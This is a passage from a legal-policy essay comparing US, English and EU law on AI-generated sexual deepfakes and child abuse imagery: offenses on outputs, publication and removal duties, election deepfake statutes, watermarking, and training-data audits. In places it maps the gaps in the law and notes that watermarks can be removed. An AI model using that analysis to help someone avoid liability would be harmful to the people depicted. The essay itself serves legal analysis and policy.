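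For now, the ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. People who kept obscene films in 1969 had rarely made them, but someone who runs an image generator at home usually both makes and possesses the images. Under the ruling, that person might avoid a possession charge but still face a production charge for the same file. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* also protects making an image in private, because only the possession charge was before it.

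### Pseudo-photographs in England and Wales

Under English law, a prosecutor does not have to show that a child existed or that an image is obscene if the image looks like a photograph. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offense to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. Section 7 defines a pseudo-photograph as an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever," that appears to be a photograph. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is under 18, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if some physical characteristics are adult.

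Courts apply the realism test to the object as a whole. Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph* describes *Goodland v DPP*, in which a man had taped part of a photograph of a naked body over a photograph of a girl. Magistrates convicted him, but the item fell outside the definition because two visibly separate pieces of paper did not appear to be a photograph. Images from modern generators seldom fall outside it for this reason, because the generators are designed to produce a single seamless picture.

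"Making" has a broad meaning in English law. In a 1999 case published by BAILII, the trial judge ruled that a man had made images by downloading existing ones for his own use. A person who types a prompt and saves the result has a much weaker argument that they did not make the image. Possession is a separate offense under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, and English law has no equivalent of *Stanley* to protect images kept at home.

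Prosecutors may also have to prove little about the defendant's state of mind. In *Regina v Hashim Hussain*, a 2022 case about real photographs, the defense argued that nothing showed the defendant knew or suspected the girls were under 18. The trial judge rejected the argument and let the case continue. A person in a generated image has no real age, so the jury has to go by the impression the image gives.

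Drawings fall under another statute, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. Section 62, headed *Possession of prohibited images of children*, covers images that are pornographic, show certain intimate or sexual content, and are "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character." According to guidance from the CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, the offense targets non-photographic images, including cartoons, manga and computer-generated pictures. Like section 1466A, it requires the content to be sufficiently offensive instead of requiring the image to look realistic.

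### Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult

For images of adults, the harm comes from using a real person's likeness against their will, so the offense depends on consent. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added two offenses to the Sexual Offences Act 2003: creating a "purported intimate image" of another person (section 66E) and requesting one (section 66F).

To prove creation, the prosecutor has to show that:

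- the accused intentionally created the image;
- it appears to be a photograph or film of the other person, who appears to be an adult and in an intimate state;
- that person did not consent to its creation; and
- the accused did not reasonably believe that she consented.

The prosecutor does not have to prove a wish to humiliate anyone or a plan to share the image. To decide whether a belief in consent was reasonable, a court considers all the circumstances, including any steps the accused took to find out whether the person consented. Suppose a man makes a nude picture of his girlfriend because she once sent him a real one. He may sincerely think she would not mind, but if he never asked her, a court could find the belief unreasonable. The accused can also escape liability by proving a reasonable excuse, which the act does not define. The government must review how that defense works and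 publish a report within two years.

The request offense applies whether or not anyone makes the image, and wherever in the world the recipient is. It also covers asking for a particular detail to be included or left out. The request must go to a person or be available for people to see. Posting "undress her" in a public thread fits this wording fairly well. It is less clear whether typing the same words into a program at home does, but if the program produces the image, the user has committed the creation offense anyway. If a filter blocks the prompt, there is no image, and the case could depend on whether the company behind the program counts as the recipient.

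Parliament passed the act in the summer of 2025, but ministers had to bring section 138 into force separately. In *Intimate Image Abuse*, the justice minister, Baroness Levitt (2026), told Parliament in January that this allowed time to manage the effects of the new law. By then the Grok episode had made the delay embarrassing, and the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says the episode prompted the government to act. On January 15, the day after X announced its wider restrictions on Grok, a minister made *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which brought both offenses into force on February 6, 2026. Neither offense was therefore in force when people used Grok to undress adults in early January, about a month earlier.

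The offenses apply in England and Wales. The online safety charity SWGfL says that the governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland are considering similar laws. When the offenses took effect, the maximum sentence was six months in prison, a fine or both. Prosecutors must bring a charge within three years of the offense and within six months of having enough evidence.

### Five hard cases

The table shows how these laws apply to five kinds of image. It has no US column for adults because neither federal provision covers an image that shows only adults. Federal law applies to deepfakes of adults only once they are published.

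| Image | Apparent child, US federal law | Apparent child, England and Wales | Apparent adult, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic swimwear picture | Section 2256(8)(C), if the child is identifiable and the display is lascivious | 1978 act, if indecent | Usually none |
| Stylized drawing | Section 1466A, if obscene | 2009 act, or 1978 act if derived from a photograph | None |
| Composite of several faces | Section 2256(8)(C), if a real child is recognizable; otherwise treated as an invented child | 1978 act, if indecent | Section 66E, if it appears to be a photograph of a real person |
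| Real adult made to look younger | Section 1466A, if obscene; possibly section 2256(8)(B) | 1978 act, if she appears under 18 and the image is indecent | Section 66E, if she still appears to be 18 or over |
| Invented person | Section 1466A, if obscene; possibly section 2256(8)(B) | 1978 act, if indecent | None |

The Grok episode typically produced realistic swimwear pictures, and the laws on adults are weakest for these. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person is in an intimate state if her genitals, buttocks or breasts are exposed, visible through transparent clothing, or covered only by underwear. But the definition excludes things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", such as ordinary beachwear. In a voyeurism case with similar wording, summarized by Casemine, a court found that a bikini was not ordinarily underwear, though some swimwear could be worn as underwear. The offense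 therefore probably doesn't cover an ordinary bikini picture, but it does cover a picture of the same woman in her underwear, or in a bikini while doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual. Many of the pictures in the Grok counts might be lawful.

An image of a clothed person is more likely to be illegal if the person is a child. Congress has declared that a lascivious exhibition does not require nudity or even a visible outline of the genitals, so a clothed picture of an identifiable child can qualify. The 1978 act requires an "indecent" image, and its interpretation section does not define that word. An ordinary family beach photograph meets neither standard.

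A stylized drawing of an adult is outside the English creation offense, even if everyone recognizes her, because it does not appear to be a photograph. A user can therefore humiliate an adult classmate by generating a sexual cartoon of her without committing this offense. The 1978 act partly addresses this problem for children by also covering an image "derived from the whole or part of a photograph," which seems to include a cartoon that someone generated from a child's photograph.

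Composite images show the difference between laws that require an identifiable person and laws that require an apparent child. If a user puts one child's face on an adult's body, the image depicts an identifiable minor under US law and is a pseudo-photograph under English law. According to the Public Defender Service's *Sentencing*, the Court of Appeal in *R v Jaycock* (2024) treated such images as pseudo-photographs and had to decide only whether to sentence the man for production or for possession. If the generator blends five children's faces so that none is recognizable, paragraph (C) no longer applies, but the English law on children still does. A blend of five women's faces may fall outside section 66E, since it may not appear to be a photograph of any particular person.

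If a generator makes a real woman look 14 in a sexual image, she is not an identifiable minor under US law unless the maker used one of her childhood pictures. English law treats the result as an image of a child, whatever her actual age. If someone makes a 16-year-old girl look 25 in a sexual image, section 66E can apply, because it depends on the apparent age in the image. Both English laws set the boundary at appearing to be 18, so a maker cannot avoid both by changing the person's apparent age.

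Neither country's laws in this group apply to images of an invented adult, because there is no real person to consent or object. The two countries differ most on images of an invented child. In England, it is illegal to make or possess a realistic indecent image of one. In the United States, a federal prosecutor will usually have to prove that the image is obscene, and under *Anderegg* even proof of obscenity does not support a charge of possessing it at home.

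### What the prosecutor can leave out

None of these offenses requires the prosecutor to prove what the model was trained on. Section 1466A covers images made "by electronic, mechanical, or other means," so its 2003 wording could apply to Stable Diffusion, which did not exist at the time. The English definition of a pseudo-photograph is just as broad. The user's liability is the same whether the model copied something close to a training picture or combined harmless parts. A user who produces a prohibited image with a filtered model, like those Creţu and colleagues tested, cannot argue in defense that the developer had removed every picture of a child it could find.

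This also makes the evidence simpler, because the file is on a computer or in a message where a jury can look at it, and nobody has to obtain the developer's training logs. Under the English realism test, investigators also don't have to establish whether a camera or a generator made a realistic indecent image of a child, because it is illegal either way. US prosecutors may need to establish this. The concurring opinion in *Anderegg*, as reproduced by Law.co, cites a warning that offenders can disguise photographs of real abuse by making them look computer-generated.

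Training data can still matter in some cases. If the accused claims that no actual minor was used, prosecutors may reply that the model was trained on photographs of real abuse. The concurring judges raised a related point about demand for such photographs. Relying on training data, however, brings back all the problems of proof that a law on outputs otherwise avoids.

### One user at a time

An output law can usually be enforced only after someone has made an image and someone else has found it. Police learned of Anderegg because Meta noticed and reported pictures he allegedly sent over Instagram. Meta would have had nothing to report if he had kept them on his laptop. Investigators later found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them CSAM, according to a court filing that The Independent reported. Nearly three years passed between Meta's report and the appeal ruling,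 and he has not yet stood trial.

The Grok episode shows that prosecuting users one by one is too slow for a popular tool. Not all of the estimated 23,000 sexualized images of children would meet a legal definition, but for each one that did, the police would have to identify an account holder, show that this person had typed the request, and prove the required state of mind. Some users would be abroad or using false names. With an open-weight model on a home computer, there may be no account or server log to start from.

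The company that runs the generator is usually harder to convict than the user. The creation offense in section 66E applies only to someone who intentionally creates an image of a particular person, and a company that has never heard of that person will deny intending to do so. The English law on sharing intimate images expressly exempts internet services through which other people share them. Parliament did not include that exemption in the creation offense, so a prosecutor could try to charge a company but would still have to prove intention.

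Offenses that depend on consent also need a victim who knows what happened. A woman whose colleague has made a nude picture of her and kept it on his phone may never find out, and the three-year limit runs from the day he made it. When the child in an image is invented, there is no victim to complain. Convicting a user also leaves the tool available, so other people will still be able to download and run Stable Diffusion even if a jury convicts Anderegg on the remaining charges.

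## Laws against publishing synthetic images

A victim is much more likely to discover a deepfake once someone has posted it, and the post usually leads back to an account. If the law bases liability on publication, the post and the account can serve as evidence. Legislatures can also require platforms to remove the image, which can happen long before a court could convict whoever posted it.

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The president signed it on May 19, 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

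### Publishing a "digital forgery"

The act has separate offenses for real and synthetic images. A "digital forgery" is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software, AI or other technical means. It must also be indistinguishable from a real one to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. The act uses an older definition of an intimate image, which covers exposed genitals, similar nudity and sexual conduct. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that bikini and lingerie pictures do not meet this definition, so many of the pictures Grok produced in January 2026 fall outside the act.

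When a forgery shows an adult, the prosecutor has to prove that:

- the accused knowingly published it online;
- the person shown did not consent to its publication;
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern; and
- the accused meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

Harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can be guilty if it harms her, even if he meant no harm. If she had agreed to let him make the picture, that would not count as agreement to publish it. The requirement about voluntary exposure fits real photographs better than forgeries, which show something that never happened.

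When the victim is a minor, the prosecutor has to prove an intent to humiliate, harass, degrade or abuse the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Images that qualify as CSAM under sections 2256 or 1466A fall under those laws instead. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an adult victim and three for a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with somewhat lower maximum sentences.

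### The first criminal cases

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, and harassed his victims through calls, texts and posts. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He was sentenced to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The other crimes probably account for most of that sentence, so the case is a poor guide to how courts will punish someone who only publishes a forgery.

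Prosecutors have also used the act against a website. In June 2026, federal authorities seized the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which held hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of politicians, journalists, athletes and other famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the American authorities, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. To issue the seizure warrant, a judge had to find only probable cause that the domains were being used for crimes under the act, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

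It is too early to say whether the act deters people from posting. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three websites from November 2024 to September 2025. During that period the House of Representatives passed the bill, and a week later the forum MrDeepfakes closed after losing a key service provider. The researchers used activity in other pornographic categories to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without these two events. Actual posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites.

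The two events came too close together for the study to separate their effects, and on one site the increase had begun before either. Some users may have moved from MrDeepfakes to the other sites. The data also end about eight months before platforms' removal duty took effect, so they cannot show whether it works. But they make it hard to argue that passing the law was enough to deter people, at least on these sites.

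### The 48-hour removal duty

A victim can have an image removed without finding out who made or posted it. The victim, or someone authorized to act for them, sends the platform a written request with a signature, contact details and enough information to locate the image. The request must also state a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual and include any information that would help the platform decide. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

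The duty is wider than the crime because the person making the request does not have to show that the publication caused harm or that the image is of no public concern. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery. It excludes email, broadband providers and most sites whose content the operator selects, such as a news site with a comment section.

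The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforces the duty. It needs evidence of the request, its date and what the platform did next, but does not have to prove how anyone made the picture. It can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and on May 19, 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which gives instructions for victims whose requests had gone unanswered. Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) expect it will take lawsuits to make companies comply fully.

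The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they seemed to have no process for removal requests. The FTC states in the letter that it is not a formal finding of a violation. A company whose tool shows each picture only to the user who requested it might argue that it does not host a forum and has published nothing. If the FTC won that argument, the company would have to remove reported pictures but could keep producing new ones.

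### What is known about removals

Congress did not require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive or reject, or how many removals they reverse. Some companies describe their own compliance. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that Meta's head of women's safety said the company had complied for several months before the deadline. Pfefferkorn has asked platforms to add the figures to their regular transparency reports, including how long removals take and how many pictures they later restore.

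*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes the best evidence, an experiment on X before the duty took effect. Researchers led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan uploaded 50 AI-generated nude pictures of invented people. Posing as the people shown, they reported 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, for which federal law sets up a removal process. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in three weeks.

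Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policy, which is a good argument for a legal duty. But the experiment covered only one platform and a small number of pictures. The experiment also gives critics of fast removal some evidence, because X took down 25 pictures at the request of people who did not exist.

Victims still have to search for the images and send a new request each time one appears on another site. The duty to remove identical copies helps less with synthetic images than with photographs, because a generator can produce dozens of slightly different versions in minutes. The act also gives victims no express right to sue. It is unsettled whether they can use a 2022 federal law that lets people sue over real intimate images, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's analysis *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

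### Wrongful takedowns

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship." The objection is mainly that the act gives platforms an incentive to remove lawful images. Suppose someone falsely claims to represent an adult performer and asks a platform to remove photographs that she published willingly. The platform risks a penalty if it wrongly refuses a request, but the act protects it from liability if it removes the photographs in good faith, even if they were lawful. Pfefferkorn adds that the act gives the person who posted the pictures no right of appeal and sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith. She worries especially about sex workers and queer and trans people, and notes that President Trump has said he would use the act against unflattering speech about himself.

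Defenders of the act can reply that the duty applies only to valid requests and that a platform has to comply only "reasonably." The protection from liability also applies only when the facts make the unlawful publication apparent. The law firm ZwillGen therefore reads the act as requiring some assessment before removal. It also warns that consent can be hard to judge, for example when someone agreed to one use of a picture but not another, and that the act gives little guidance on how far to investigate.

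The reply shows that a platform may check requests, but not that it has much reason to. Fast removal still matters to the victim, because other users can copy an image within hours, while a platform can usually restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake. Congress could have kept the deadline and still let the person who posted the image contest its removal. US copyright law has such a process and also makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* supports the removal duty, but it also warns about abusive requests and asks companies to publish more about their decisions. Without that information, nobody outside the platforms can tell how common wrongful removals are.

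### The British version

In February 2026, the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would create a 48-hour removal duty, the same time limit as in the American *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The amendment would add to the Online Safety Act 2023, which already requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, supervises how they do it. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, by contrast, an American platform's duty to remove an intimate image begins only when it receives a request.

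The government also said that victims should have to report an image only once, instead of to each platform. That would address the burden Li describes if platforms share a reliable way of recognizing the image. The maximum fine would be 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, that is $100 million, equal to the maximum US penalties for about 1,900 violations.

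### Election deepfakes

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls had labeled the video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such manipulation should be illegal and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2655 and AB 2839.

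Minnesota already had a criminal law on the subject. Section 609.771 of its statutes, passed in 2023, defines a deepfake as a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows speech or conduct that never took place. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means, which excludes an ordinary impressionist. A person commits the crime by spreading a deepfake without the consent of the person shown, if they:

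- know that it is a deepfake, or recklessly disregard whether it is;
- intend to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election; and
- act within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting has begun for a primary or general election.

Most people who post about candidates intend to influence an election, so that requirement is easy to meet. The statute does not require an intent to deceive. A campaign volunteer who reposts a deepfake to expose it knows that it is fake and hopes to affect the vote, so the statute could cover the volunteer as well as the person who made the deepfake.

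Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, asked a federal court to block the statute while their case against it continued. In January 2025 the judge refused. Kohls could not show that the statute threatened him, because his videos were labeled parodies that a reasonable person would not believe. Franson had shared one of them, but had waited too long after the statute passed to claim she urgently needed protection. The Eighth Circuit decided the appeal, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in February 2026, but the appeal concerned this request for a temporary order and did not settle whether the statute is constitutional.

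X Corp. also challenged the statute in April 2025. It argues that the statute violates the First Amendment, is too vague, and conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Kohls in effect presented himself as a maker of deepfakes, which X Corp. does not have to do. X Corp. argues that a platform facing criminal charges would remove lawful political posts to be safe. Critics of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* make a similar prediction about intimate images.

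A federal trial court ruled against both California statutes. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label certain deceptive election content. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 prevented California from enforcing it against the platforms that had sued, including X. A state removal duty is more vulnerable to this argument than a federal one, because a state cannot override Section 230 but Congress can amend it.

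AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content as well as to platforms. Liability required malice, meaning that the person knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The law allowed parody if the video carried a disclosure at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls said the disclosure would have filled his whole screen. Mendez blocked most of the statute in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 under the First Amendment.

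### Why deception matters more in election law

An election deepfake does its harm when voters believe it, so a clear label can remove the harm that justifies a law against it. If viewers understand that a politician did not say the words in a video, the video is a joke or an insult about that politician, which US law strongly protects. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a well-known preacher because readers could not reasonably have taken it as fact.

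In the United States, falsity alone is not enough to justify a ban. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals, and rejected the idea that false statements as a class fall outside the First Amendment. Much of the concern is that prosecutors and governors, who have their own interest in elections, would decide what is false. Requiring an intent to deceive protects people who make honest mistakes, and an exception for parody protects satirists. But deceivers can exploit both protections, for example by adding a tiny label or claiming afterwards that the video was a joke.

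A woman whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her is humiliated whether or not they believe it is real. The site CFAKE was seized even though its visitors presumably knew the images were fake. Accordingly, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*'s offense covering images of adults requires no intent to deceive and has no exception for labels or parody. But the image must look authentic when viewed as a whole, and a defense lawyer may argue that a fake nude with "AI-generated" printed across it does not. If a court accepted that argument, the poster would escape liability even though the label did little to reduce the harm to the victim.

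The two kinds of law overlap when a satirist publishes a realistic nude picture of a president. The satirist would argue that the picture involves a matter of public concern, and prosecutors would have to prove that it does not. Congress needed a limit like this because political speech can be sexual, but the act sets no standard for distinguishing commentary on an official from ordinary sexual humiliation.

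### Marking what AI produces

Some legislatures try to make deception harder by requiring marks on AI output instead of banning particular images. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generators must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as standard editing. Those who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works, they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This is much less strict than California's rule on text size.

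Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments gave providers with generators already on the market until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks. The duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it misses many people who make sexual images of classmates or share political fakes as a hobby.

Providers can attach a record of an image's origin to the file or hide a signal in the picture itself. The attached record can hold more information, but it is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or a platform converts the file. A hidden signal usually lasts longer, although researchers have found that determined users can often weaken or remove it. Someone running an open-weight model at home may be able to skip the marking step.

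Marks are most useful when the person sharing an image is careless or honest. A platform can detect them automatically and show a label, even after someone reposts a video like Kohls's without the original description. But the absence of a mark does not prove that a picture is real, and voters who rely on marks may trust an unmarked fake more than they should. A deceiver can also add a false mark to a genuine photograph and dismiss it as AI-generated.

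## Laws that turn on training data

A training-data law can apply while a developer is still collecting material, before anyone has generated a picture that a platform could label or a prosecutor could bring charges over. There are four main kinds. Possession laws make it a crime to hold illegal images, including in a dataset. Screening laws require or encourage developers to find and remove those images. Some CSAM statutes cover a generated picture because its maker used a real child's image to create it. Disclosure laws make developers publish information about their training data.

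### Illegal images in public datasets

Neither US nor English law has a general exception that lets a developer keep CSAM to train a model. But when a developer has billions of pictures, nobody has looked at most of them. US federal law punishes only knowing possession, and English law gives a defense to someone who had not seen an image and had no reason to suspect what it was. An audit that finds illegal images can therefore change the legal position of everyone who holds a copy of the dataset.

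The best-known audit examined LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. The German nonprofit LAION compiled it, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. LAION published only the links and captions, so a developer who wanted to train on the pictures had to download them, and then held copies of whatever the links led to.

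In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, looked for known abuse images without viewing them. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the search covered more than 32 million entries and concentrated on pictures that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. Thiel mainly used PhotoDNA, which computes a picture's fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of abuse images that child-protection organizations have already identified. He also used other hashes, searched for pictures similar to the matches, and ran classifiers to find new candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, then checked the matches.

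404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM and that outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed links are about one in every 5.8 million. Thiel considered the count a significant underestimate and concluded that anyone who had downloaded the whole dataset, even in late 2023, held thousands of illegal images.

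LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) says it obtained about 16 million hashes from the Canadian charity and its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation, as well as Thiel's list. It compared them with hashes of the LAION-5B pictures, which it had computed a year earlier for an unrelated security project, so it could find matches without opening any suspect pictures. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that the Stanford audit had confirmed.

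LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then. But the limit covers only images that the organizations already knew about. The hashes LAION used also change completely when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so they miss altered copies that PhotoDNA might recognize. LAION partly allowed for this by also removing about 65 million entries with both a very high explicitness score and suspicious words in the text, though almost all of those entries were presumably lawful.

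A smaller dataset had a much higher proportion of abuse images. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* described an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The charity found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that it knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed known victims. The collection had been downloadable since June 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

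The NudeNet case complicates any rule that a model is unlawful if it learned from illegal images. Developers use nudity detectors to clean other datasets, so destroying those built on NudeNet might make it harder to find abuse images elsewhere. Possession law doesn't create this problem, because it requires people to delete the pictures and does not mention models, but this also means a developer can train a model, delete the illegal pictures and go on selling the model.

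### Screening before training

A U.S. Senate bill, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, would encourage developers to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before they train. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced it in July 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training data.

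Developers who follow the framework would be protected only from lawsuits over detecting, removing and reporting material, and would lose that protection if they were reckless or grossly negligent. Victims could still sue over what the finished model produces. This limit is sensible because a developer could otherwise check its data and use that as a defense for releasing a dangerous product.

The bill imposes no penalty on a developer who ignores the framework, and it covers only datasets collected with automated crawlers or scrapers. It excludes pictures that a company licenses, receives directly from users or generates itself. The Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025) says the bill would help stop image generators from creating child pornography. The filtering experiments suggest this is optimistic, because a model can still combine the lawful pictures that remain.

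At least one large company, Amazon, already screens its training data. In 2025, it found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected CSAM in material gathered for its AI models and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). It reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon and all its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports in 2024, though not every report turns out to be CSAM.

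The reports were of little use to investigators. Amazon said only that the material came from external sources. It told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). If a developer discards the web address where it found a picture, the police cannot trace whoever posted it and the host may never take it down. A screening law that required developers to keep the source of each picture would help victims much more than one that required only deletion.

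The public also misunderstood the reports. Pfefferkorn notes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, but for months news stories treated them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. A legislature that relied on those headlines could have regulated outputs to address a problem in training data.

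### Images "used in creating" other images

Under Texas law, whether a picture is illegal can depend on both its content and the material used to make it. Section 43.26 of the state's penal code, which *S.B. No. 1621* rewrote in 2025, makes it a crime to possess a sexual depiction of a child. Besides real photographs, this covers a depiction of someone who is recognizable as an actual person and whose image as a child "was used in creating, adapting, or modifying the visual material." The prosecutor must prove both facts, although the statute makes this easier with a presumption.

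The statute does not define "used," so it is unclear how far back in the process a court can look. Three cases show the range:

- A man uploads a girl's school photograph to an image editor, which returns a sexual picture of her. He has used her image in the most ordinary sense.
- He trains an adapter on 30 photographs of her and then generates pictures from text alone. No photograph goes in at the last step, but the adapter exists only to reproduce her appearance, so a court would probably reach the same result.
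- He types a description into a general model, and the result happens to resemble a girl whose photograph was among billions in the training data. Her photograph helped to create the model, but its connection to this picture is remote and perhaps impossible to prove.

Another Texas statute from the same year, *S.B. No. 20*, suggests that the third case falls outside the wording. It criminalizes using a real child's image "with the intent to train" an AI model to produce child pornography, so the legislators evidently knew how to mention training when they meant it. A prosecutor could reply that the two statutes have different purposes, since S.B. 20 applies even if the model never produces anything. The Legislature also wrote the "used in creating" wording earlier, in 2023, so the contrast is not conclusive.

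A stronger reason to read "used" narrowly is that Texas law presumes a depiction shows an actual child, under either part of the definition, unless the defense rebuts this. A defendant can try to rebut it with his prompts and the files on his computer. If any use in training counted, he might have to prove what was in a developer's dataset, which he cannot see.

If Texas prosecutors cannot connect the picture to a real child, they can charge a separate offense that S.B. 1621 created for depictions of a "computer-generated child" who is virtually indistinguishable from an actual one. This offense does not depend on what anyone used to make the picture. Its basic sentence for possession is 180 days to two years, compared with two to ten years when the depiction is of a real child. It also does not require obscenity, so it is open to the First Amendment argument that succeeded in *Ashcroft*.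 The training-data wording therefore affects the sentence, and possibly whether the conviction survives an appeal.

S.B. 20's training offense covers innocent photographs as well as illegal ones, but it requires intent to produce CSAM. It can apply to someone who trains an adapter on a neighbor's holiday pictures with that intent, but not to a developer who carelessly scrapes the same pictures for a general image generator.

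### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content, even if the models are open-weight. The duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the European Commission's template, a provider names the main public datasets it used, lists the web domains from which it scraped the most content, and states whether it trained on users' data or synthetic data. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content.

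A journalist can learn from such a summary whether a company used a dataset that later failed an audit, but an abuse survivor can't learn from it whether the dataset included her picture. Domain names reveal little, because almost every developer that scrapes the web will list at least one of the sites involved. The Register reported that the links found at Stanford led to Reddit, Twitter and WordPress as well as pornographic sites.

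In the United States, copyright owners have prompted the main proposals to make developers disclose their training data. One bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) would let copyright owners subpoena a developer to learn which of their works it had trained on. Another, from Senator Adam Schiff, would fine developers who do not disclose the copyrighted works they used. According to PYMNTS, developers object to the cost of identifying tens of millions of works and fear that disclosure will attract lawsuits. A photographer could use the subpoena to ask about a picture she took, but a child in the picture usually could not, because the child does not own the copyright.

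### The argument from tainted training

The Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Ashcroft* is the main obstacle to a US ban on realistic images of invented children, because no child is harmed in producing them. Training data offer a possible way around it. The argument is that a child was harmed after all, because the model learned from photographs of real abuse. It depends on four premises:

1. Under *Ferber*, the government may ban an image whose production harmed a real child, even if the image is not obscene.
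2. Someone trained the model on photographs of real abuse.
3. The generated picture depends on those photographs.
4. Generating or circulating the picture therefore harms the children in them, in the way that *Ferber* had in mind.

The Supreme Court settled the first premise in 1982. The others depend on how someone built the model.

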